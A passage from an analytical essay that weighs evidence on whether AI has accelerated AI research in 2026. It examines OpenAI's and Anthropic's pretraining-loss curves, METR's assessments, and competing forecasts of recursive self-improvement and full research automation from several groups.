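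Larger training runs are another possible cause. OpenAI could have scaled up after GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5 even though the company's total supply of chips was growing. GPT-4.5, a very large model for its time, had about the same loss in early 2025 as GPT-5.5 had in 2026. Part of the later drop in loss therefore only regained a level OpenAI had already reached by using enough compute, this time with models it could afford to run widely.

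gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, combines the extra compute with a backlog of human research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then solved the problem, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and trained several larger models in quick succession on chips it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be enough for this. gw calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

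A rough calculation supports that view. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from about September 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen by 0.15 in the three and a half years since GPT-4, or 0.043 a year. That is about twice the slope before February 2026 and just over a quarter of the slope after it. A company that made steady progress but released the results late would produce the same flat stretch and sudden drop.

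AI agents may still have helped fix the pretraining problems or made the later models better than the backlog alone would have. But the bend isn't evidence that they did, because the backlog would have produced one anyway.

The measurement may also have exaggerated the plateau. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the measurement may not account for this. With larger tokens, the same text contains fewer of them, and each is harder to predict. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 900 under the new one, and two models assign the whole passage the same probability. If the old model's loss is 0.91 per token, the new model's is 1.01, although it predicts the text equally well. A real improvement of 10 per cent would then leave the loss per token unchanged.

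Toby Ord also suggests that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that an artefact explains the pattern. The tokenizer change came well before 2026, so it could make the plateau look flatter but could not by itself produce the later drop.

### Anthropic's milder bend

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to OpenAI on 4 December by publishing his company's curve. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures only the pretrained model, before any reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

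According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test texts, so their loss levels and yearly falls aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic's curve bends only mildly, which fits the idea that much of OpenAI's sharper bend came from a stall at OpenAI. If AI discoveries were the main cause of both bends, Anthropic's should be sharp too, since its researchers rely on AI at least as heavily as OpenAI's do. A mild bend is compatible with some help from AI, but it is weak evidence for a sudden change across the industry.

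The benchmark scores make this harder to interpret. Anthropic's capability scores began to rise much faster, while its loss began to fall only slightly faster. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index, MCI, shows a change in trend at that time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150.0, 155.1 and 158.6 on the ECI. Given their release dates, scores rose by about 15 points a year both before and after December 2025, even though OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly around then.

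### When loss and capability part

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has an ECI capability score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, even though the pretrained model behind o3 had about the same loss as GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gap to reinforcement learning. At about 4.5 ECI points per doubling of compute, as in the earlier calibration, the 22-point gap corresponds to nearly five doublings, or roughly 30 times the training compute.

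The reason is that loss and benchmarks test different things. Loss measures how well a pretrained model predicts someone else's text, a task that doesn't let it work through a problem. On a benchmark, a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens, try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Reinforcement learning trains it to do this well. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly improved capability with almost no change in loss.

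In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a measure based on loss would miss, using reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models whose pretrained versions had the same perplexity, ECI scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as the best scores for open models overall, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or a mixture. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models, which may use much more reinforcement learning.

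In a research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation for the mismatch at OpenAI. Models differ in how well they predict a single token, which loss measures, and in how much they gain from writing many tokens. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in the second way before 2026 and more in the first way since then. The ECI and MCI let models write as many tokens as are useful, so they reflect both kinds of improvement.

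Suppose, using made-up numbers, that capability rises by 15 points a year. Before 2026, better pretraining contributes 2 points and better use of the model's output contributes 13. After that, pretraining contributes 10 and better use of output contributes 5. The trend in loss would change sharply in 2026, but the capability score would keep rising in a straight line.

METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a note with less review than its research reports. For it to hold, one source of progress must have slowed down at about the time the other sped up. That would be a strange coincidence if the two were unrelated, but they may be linked. If OpenAI moved staff and chips from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, the move would have slowed the first and sped up the second. In that case, the company's loss curve reflects a change in research direction and gives little information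 about the overall pace.

### An earlier acceleration without coding agents

Capability scores had sped up once before, around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI found this acceleration in three of the four metrics it tested. Scores for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as those for other models, though Epoch AI couldn't establish the exact rate from the data.

The fourth metric, an index built from the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these restricted conditions. Progress therefore accelerated on most measures, but the acceleration depended on the kind of task, as one would expect from a new training method.

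Coding agents can't have caused that speed-up, because they were still too weak to help much. It came from people finding a way to train models to reason. The pace of progress can therefore double without a self-improvement loop.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer suspects that large-scale reasoning training also explains METR's finding about Anthropic. The 2024 acceleration in the best ECI scores came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed none at the time. Anthropic's scores sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. If AI had added a new acceleration on top of the old one, the best models would now be improving at four times the original pace. Instead, each company's pace has roughly doubled once, and Anthropic's doubling may simply reflect a later start on large-scale reasoning training.

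METR's staff saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current pace to AI. Their judgment deserves some weight, but the relevant evidence is not public. METR also thinks non-AI factors helped in late 2025, which fits part of nostalgebraist's account, but the two would disagree about why the pace stayed high through 2026. A new training method can keep producing gains for more than a year, as one did at OpenAI, so a sustained faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI had become the main cause.

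### Counting discoveries

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. These counts don't depend on how a company trains or scores its models.

Only the records for algorithms bear directly on the self-improvement loop. A model that finds software flaws or proves theorems faster is more capable, but those discoveries don't make the next training run cheaper. The number of discoveries also depends on how much effort goes into searching. If ten times as many agents search for flaws and find twice as many in the same time, discovery has sped up, but each agent finds only a fifth as many on average.

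METR had counted five AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun by that month, too few to have changed the contest's pace much. But private companies give agents far more compute than hobbyists do and don't publish their discoveries. A public data series could therefore stay flat while research inside the companies accelerated.

### From a trend to a cause

Within the same twelve months, companies used better agents, trained larger models, bought more chips, expanded reinforcement learning and hired staff. A bend in a curve can show when progress sped up, but each of these changes could have contributed.

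Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, a doubled pace would not show that the loop sustains itself. In the earlier growth model, when outside inputs grow steadily, a loop with feedback strength s eventually multiplies the growth of algorithmic efficiency by 1/(1 − s). Cotra's estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing 2.5 to 3 times as fast would then imply a strength of 0.6 to 0.67. A loop of that strength is powerful, but it would fade if staff and chips stopped growing.

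A loop with a strength above one would also double the pace of progress at some point, but the pace would then keep rising. METR's estimate compares two average paces, and one year of data from a handful of models is too little to show whether the pace rose within that year.

For OpenAI's loss, the competing explanations make different predictions:

| Cause of the faster fall | Loss plotted against training compute | Loss over the next year |
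|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | New models lie on the same curve as old ones | Falls quickly only while training compute grows quickly |
| Backlog of human research | New models drop below the old curve | Slows down after the backlog runs out |
| Discoveries made by AI | New models drop below the old curve | Keeps falling quickly, or speeds up |
| Quirk of the test sample | Depends on the text | The bend is missing on other texts |

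Raschka has asked OpenAI for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall in loss larger training runs can explain. OpenAI would need to publish one more number for each model, its training compute. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the tokenizer problem, and testing on a second text, written after all the models had finished training, would show whether the bend appears only on OpenAI's old code.

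Separating human discoveries from AI ones requires more detailed records. For each change to the training recipe, a company could record when the idea first appeared, whether a person or an agent proposed it, and how much compute it saved at several scales. If most of the gain came from ideas that people had written down by 2024, gw's explanation would be right. But these records wouldn't show how much agents sped up the testing of ideas that people had proposed but would have taken years to test without them. To measure that effect, a company could give randomly chosen projects an older model and see how far they fall behind.

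At 0.156 a year, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate of 0.022. OpenAI's next few models should therefore show whether the fast pace was temporary, unless the company holds them back. Pachocki proposed publishing loss partly so that companies could agree on limits and wait at each one until they can monitor their models well enough. Under such limits, the curve could flatten while research continues to accelerate, because, as Lorica notes from Anthropic's response, companies would have reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning and could use the wait to find better ways to train.

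## What forecasters conclude about timing

Forecasts of the self-improvement loop use the uncertain numbers from the previous sections to estimate dates. They are weaker evidence than those numbers because they add no new measurements, but they show which inputs matter most.

### How a simulation works

A simulation typically advances in small steps, such as a month. It starts with a company's chips, staff and algorithmic efficiency, and calculates effective compute. From that it estimates how much of the research AI can do. It then combines AI labour, human labour and experimental compute into research effort, and uses a growth equation such as Jones's to update algorithmic efficiency for the next step.

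The automation schedule, the rule that links effective compute to the share of work AI can do, is often an S-shaped curve. Suppose AI can do half of the research tasks today, which is odds of 1 to 1. Reaching 99 per cent means raising the odds to 99 to 1. That takes a little over four years if each year of progress triples the odds, or about two years if each year multiplies them by ten.

If people still do the last 1 per cent of the work and AI does the rest instantly, each researcher gets 100 times as much done. As in the earlier table for labour and compute, research goes ten times as fast if the elasticity of substitution is one, but less than twice as fast if it is 0.5. The return to research determines whether the faster pace builds on itself or fades.

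Forecasters don't know any of these inputs precisely, so they usually draw each one from a range, run the simulation thousands of times and report the median date. The spread of dates reflects uncertainty about the inputs, but not the chance that the equations are wrong.

### How large a jump?

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written for Forethought, starts at the point where AI can do all the research. Its main inputs are the initial speed-up from full automation, the return to research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

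A simplified calculation shows how the inputs interact. Suppose that training compute used to quadruple each year and algorithmic efficiency used to triple, so effective compute grew 12-fold. Three years of progress is then a 1,728-fold gain, and on fixed chips software has to supply all of it. If λ is one, the growth rate of efficiency changes as A^(1 − 1/r), where r is the return to research. The gain takes this long:

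| Initial speed-up of software progress | Return of 0.8 | Return of 1 | Return of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.9 years | 3.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 8 times | 2.5 years | 10 months | 6 months |
| 32 times | 7 months | 2.5 months | 1.5 months |

The initial speed-up matters about as much as the return for a jump of this size, but the return matters far more for ten years of progress. With an initial speed-up of 8, ten years of progress takes about eight months if the return is 1.2, almost three years if it is 1, and more than two centuries if it is 0.8. That much progress also requires a 60-billion-fold gain in efficiency, which may be more than is possible in software.

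In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) revises his November views on when full automation will arrive and whether an explosion would follow. He calls METR's assessment of Anthropic strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. Evidence that AI already speeds up research a lot suggests that full automation will arrive sooner, but whether progress then keeps accelerating on fixed chips also depends on how much each further gain in research effort achieves.

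Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also considers the objection that many algorithmic gains appear only as training runs grow. He accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion, but probably only slightly, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows only 1.4-fold between quarterly comparisons, so companies can't mistake much of its effect for better algorithms. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data.

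### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, also simulates the years before full automation in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the model, AI first automates coding and then acquires "research taste", the judgement to choose good experiments. The December 2025 version predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point.

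*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives a new median date for Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of an "automated coder", mid-2028 instead of late 2029. An automated coder is an AI system that an AI company would keep using for software engineering even if the alternative were to lay off all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo now assumed that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an automated coder needs an 80 per cent time horizon of one year instead of three.

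With a starting horizon of one hour and 2,000 working hours in a year, those two changes reduce the time required from 69 months (12.6 doublings) to 44 months (11 doublings). The group's own dates are earlier because its model allows each doubling to take less time than the last.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that an automated coder may not correspond to any finite time horizon. They added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It extrapolates uplift minus one, which is zero when AI doesn't help. If uplift starts at 2 and the amount above one doubles every six months, uplift reaches 5 after a year and 33 after two and a half years. This method avoids having to choose a time horizon for an automated coder, but forecasters still have to decide how much uplift one would provide.

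In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. In August, before METR published the assessment, even the group's most aggressive simulation had shown less than a 4 per cent chance of a pace that high by November.

A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is more surprising than it may sound. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, Todd put researchers' true uplift at about 1.6. Because progress also depends on compute, Todd expected this uplift to speed up overall progress only 1.2-fold. If the same relationship holds, a 1.7-fold speed-up would require an uplift of about 4.

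All the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Several methods gave similar dates:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
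| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, assuming software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Full simulation, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because several of their methods rely on the same few figures from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest reason for their revision, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall speed-up were only 1.3 times.

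Another problem with the February date is that the group based it only on simulated histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, which were rare. Those runs probably needed extreme values for several inputs at once. If the model rarely produced a 1.7-fold speed-up because one of its equations is faulty, those values may not be right, and forecasts based on them could be badly wrong. Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gives a later date. The group looked for the error in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

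The AI 2027 scenario has a mixed track record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised their estimate to about 75 per cent. Yet they and their colleagues now estimate that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Perhaps less capable systems help research more than the forecasters had assumed, or METR's estimate is too high. On 2 December, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) still referred readers to the November forecast.

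### Kwa's eight parameters

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures model. It predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032.

The model's main inputs are the growth of compute and human labour, the returns to research, and the rate at which AI takes over tasks as effective compute rises. Kwa's assumptions are deliberately conservative. People always do some of the work, and the model leaves out the superhuman research taste that produces earlier dates in the larger model.

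The automation schedule directly affects the date. In the earlier example, 99 per cent automation came two years sooner if the odds rose tenfold each year than if they tripled, before counting any feedback. Kwa's forecast also predates most of the 2026 evidence, including his own July argument that AI plausibly more than doubles what Anthropic's researchers get done. METR's notes up to mid-November don't include a revised forecast.

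### What a tenfold gain in effective compute is worth

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tries to translate a rate, "five years of progress in one year," into what the resulting systems could do. Its median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the first year after full automation, growth that would have taken five years at the old pace of about 15-fold a year.

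A company could use better algorithms to run more copies of a model, run each copy faster or make the model more capable. Redwood Research guesses that each tenfold gain in effective compute could provide three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 1.2 standard deviation improvement in ability, all at once. The standard deviations refer to the spread of ability within a profession. In a field of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone five above would be slightly better than the very best.

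| | At full automation | After a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running in parallel | 20,000 | About 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | About 200 times |
| Ability in AI research | Around the tenth-best human | More than six standard deviations above the best human |

The improvement in ability is the least certain part of the forecast. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on several human exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. On programming and mathematics tests, OpenAI's o1 scored about one standard deviation higher than o1-preview, and o3 scored about one higher than o1. Rough comparisons with brain size and with the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggest larger gains, from two to six standard deviations per tenfold increase.

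None of these comparisons shows how much extra ability would add to research progress far beyond the human range. The best AI researchers achieve much more than typical ones, which suggests that returns to skill remain high near the top of that range. But a system six standard deviations better might still add little if progress depended mainly on waiting for experiments. The simulations also need an estimate of how ability translates into progress, because each round of research depends on what the new systems can do.

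Redwood Research also warns against counting the same acceleration twice. Suppose AI went from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best in one year, while progress ran at three times the old pace. That step took three years' worth of progress at the old pace, so another five years' worth would produce roughly 1.7 more steps of the same size. Dividing five by the one calendar year would wrongly give five steps, because that year already included the speedup.

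### An avalanche from 2027?

Overfeed.news reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. He doesn't predict that this will happen or give a probability. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) lists OpenAI's supporting evidence, including rising success rates on research tasks and contributions by its coding agent, Codex, to insights about pretraining.

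He also expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace of 2026, getting there would take only about half a year, even without an avalanche. But it is hard to know what a model with that loss could do. Yudkowsky, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the fullest argument from mathematics in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

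Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Toby Ord replies that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is little evidence of AI asking profound new questions. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, because AI companies mostly want a training recipe that works, whereas mathematicians want to understand something. Persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas could therefore achieve a lot. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier from ideas already available.

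The comparison with formal proof is weakest in testing. A computer can check a formal proof conclusively, but a tireless agent that proposed the Transformer in 2015 would still have needed expensive experiments to find out how much the architecture's advantage grows with scale.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers the critic Cindy Wu, who argues that much of the work in AI research is defining a good measure of progress. Patel proposes several measures, such as loss on unseen text, how fast a model masters a new video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. A model that improved on all of these would probably be more capable in general. But only loss is already measured routinely, and it misses most of the progress from reinforcement learning.

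Wu also doubts that AI can automate the work on data. In a study that Patel commissioned, better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better architectures did. Most of the gains came from filtering text and generating synthetic data. Machine learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, which makes automation easier to imagine. But the study used public datasets, so it can't show how much leading companies gain from the expert-written material they buy.

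### Why others expect a weaker loop

Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, co-wrote the study that found a return of about 0.83 for chess software. In a conversation with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives around a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent.

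Erdil doubts that better AI could keep finding large improvements with a fixed supply of chips and data. Self-improvement might continue for a while and then slow to a halt. Kokotajlo replies that fully automated research would probably remove today's limitations, such as models' need for huge amounts of data. That may be right, but it assumes that the automated researchers overcome those limitations before their progress slows.

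Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Since a self-sustaining loop has a feedback strength of 1, this implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, close to what Cunningham and colleagues' numbers give if labour has a weight of only one third. Their higher estimate, 0.585, would need to rise only 1.7-fold to reach 1.

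METR's assessment offers the best counterargument to Naam. With steady outside inputs, a feedback strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would eventually raise the growth of algorithmic efficiency by only 11 to 25 per cent. If AI has sped up overall progress at Anthropic even 1.3-fold, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more, because chips also contribute to the total. The feedback would then be stronger than Naam thinks, though its strength could still be below one. Naam published in September, before METR's assessment, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

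Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, calls the process "lossy self-improvement", meaning that AI becomes central to building better AI but friction wastes part of each gain. For example, agents may repeat one another's work, or a company may lack the chips to test their ideas. These losses compound, so if a gain passes through three stages and each preserves 80 per cent of what reaches it, about half remains.

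But a loop can sustain itself despite such losses. If a gain would otherwise lead to a second one 2.5 times as large, losing half still leaves a factor of 1.25. Lambert's argument therefore cannot rule out acceleration without a measurement of the losses. It better supports the claim that the loop will fall short of the simplest simulations, which assume that every extra AI worker is useful and every discovery goes straight into the next model.

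### What the disagreement is about

The forecasts are hard to compare because they have different end points:

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kwa | AI does 99 per cent of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can do all white-collar work | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |
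| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any expert | About 20 per cent before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Forecast dates vary partly because forecasters define automation differently. A company could automate its AI research in 2027 and still be years away from automating every other job. Full automation of research also has several definitions. Redwood Research defines it as the point where removing all but five or ten people would slow progress by less than 5 per cent. Automating 99 per cent of the work might not meet that definition, because losing the people who do the last 1 per cent could stop the work completely.

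Kwa's date and the AI Futures Project's are five years apart, mainly because their automation schedules differ. Kwa's model is similar to theirs but simpler, leaves out superhuman research taste, and uses no data from after February. The five-year gap is therefore weak evidence about the return to research.

For Erdil and Kokotajlo, the return and the supply of chips matter more. Suppose both gave a 60 per cent chance to full automation of AI research before 2029. If Kokotajlo then saw an 85 per cent chance that an explosion would follow in time, and Erdil a 30 per cent chance, their overall figures would be 51 and 18 per cent, close to the ones they gave. Different automation dates could also produce these figures, but Erdil names the software loop as the main disagreement, so most of the gap probably comes from what they expect to happen after automation.

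It is harder to work out how much of that remaining gap comes from the return and how much from the supply of chips. A forecaster who expects the loop to fizzle out may be assuming a return below one or too few chips for experiments, and readers can't tell which from a single probability.
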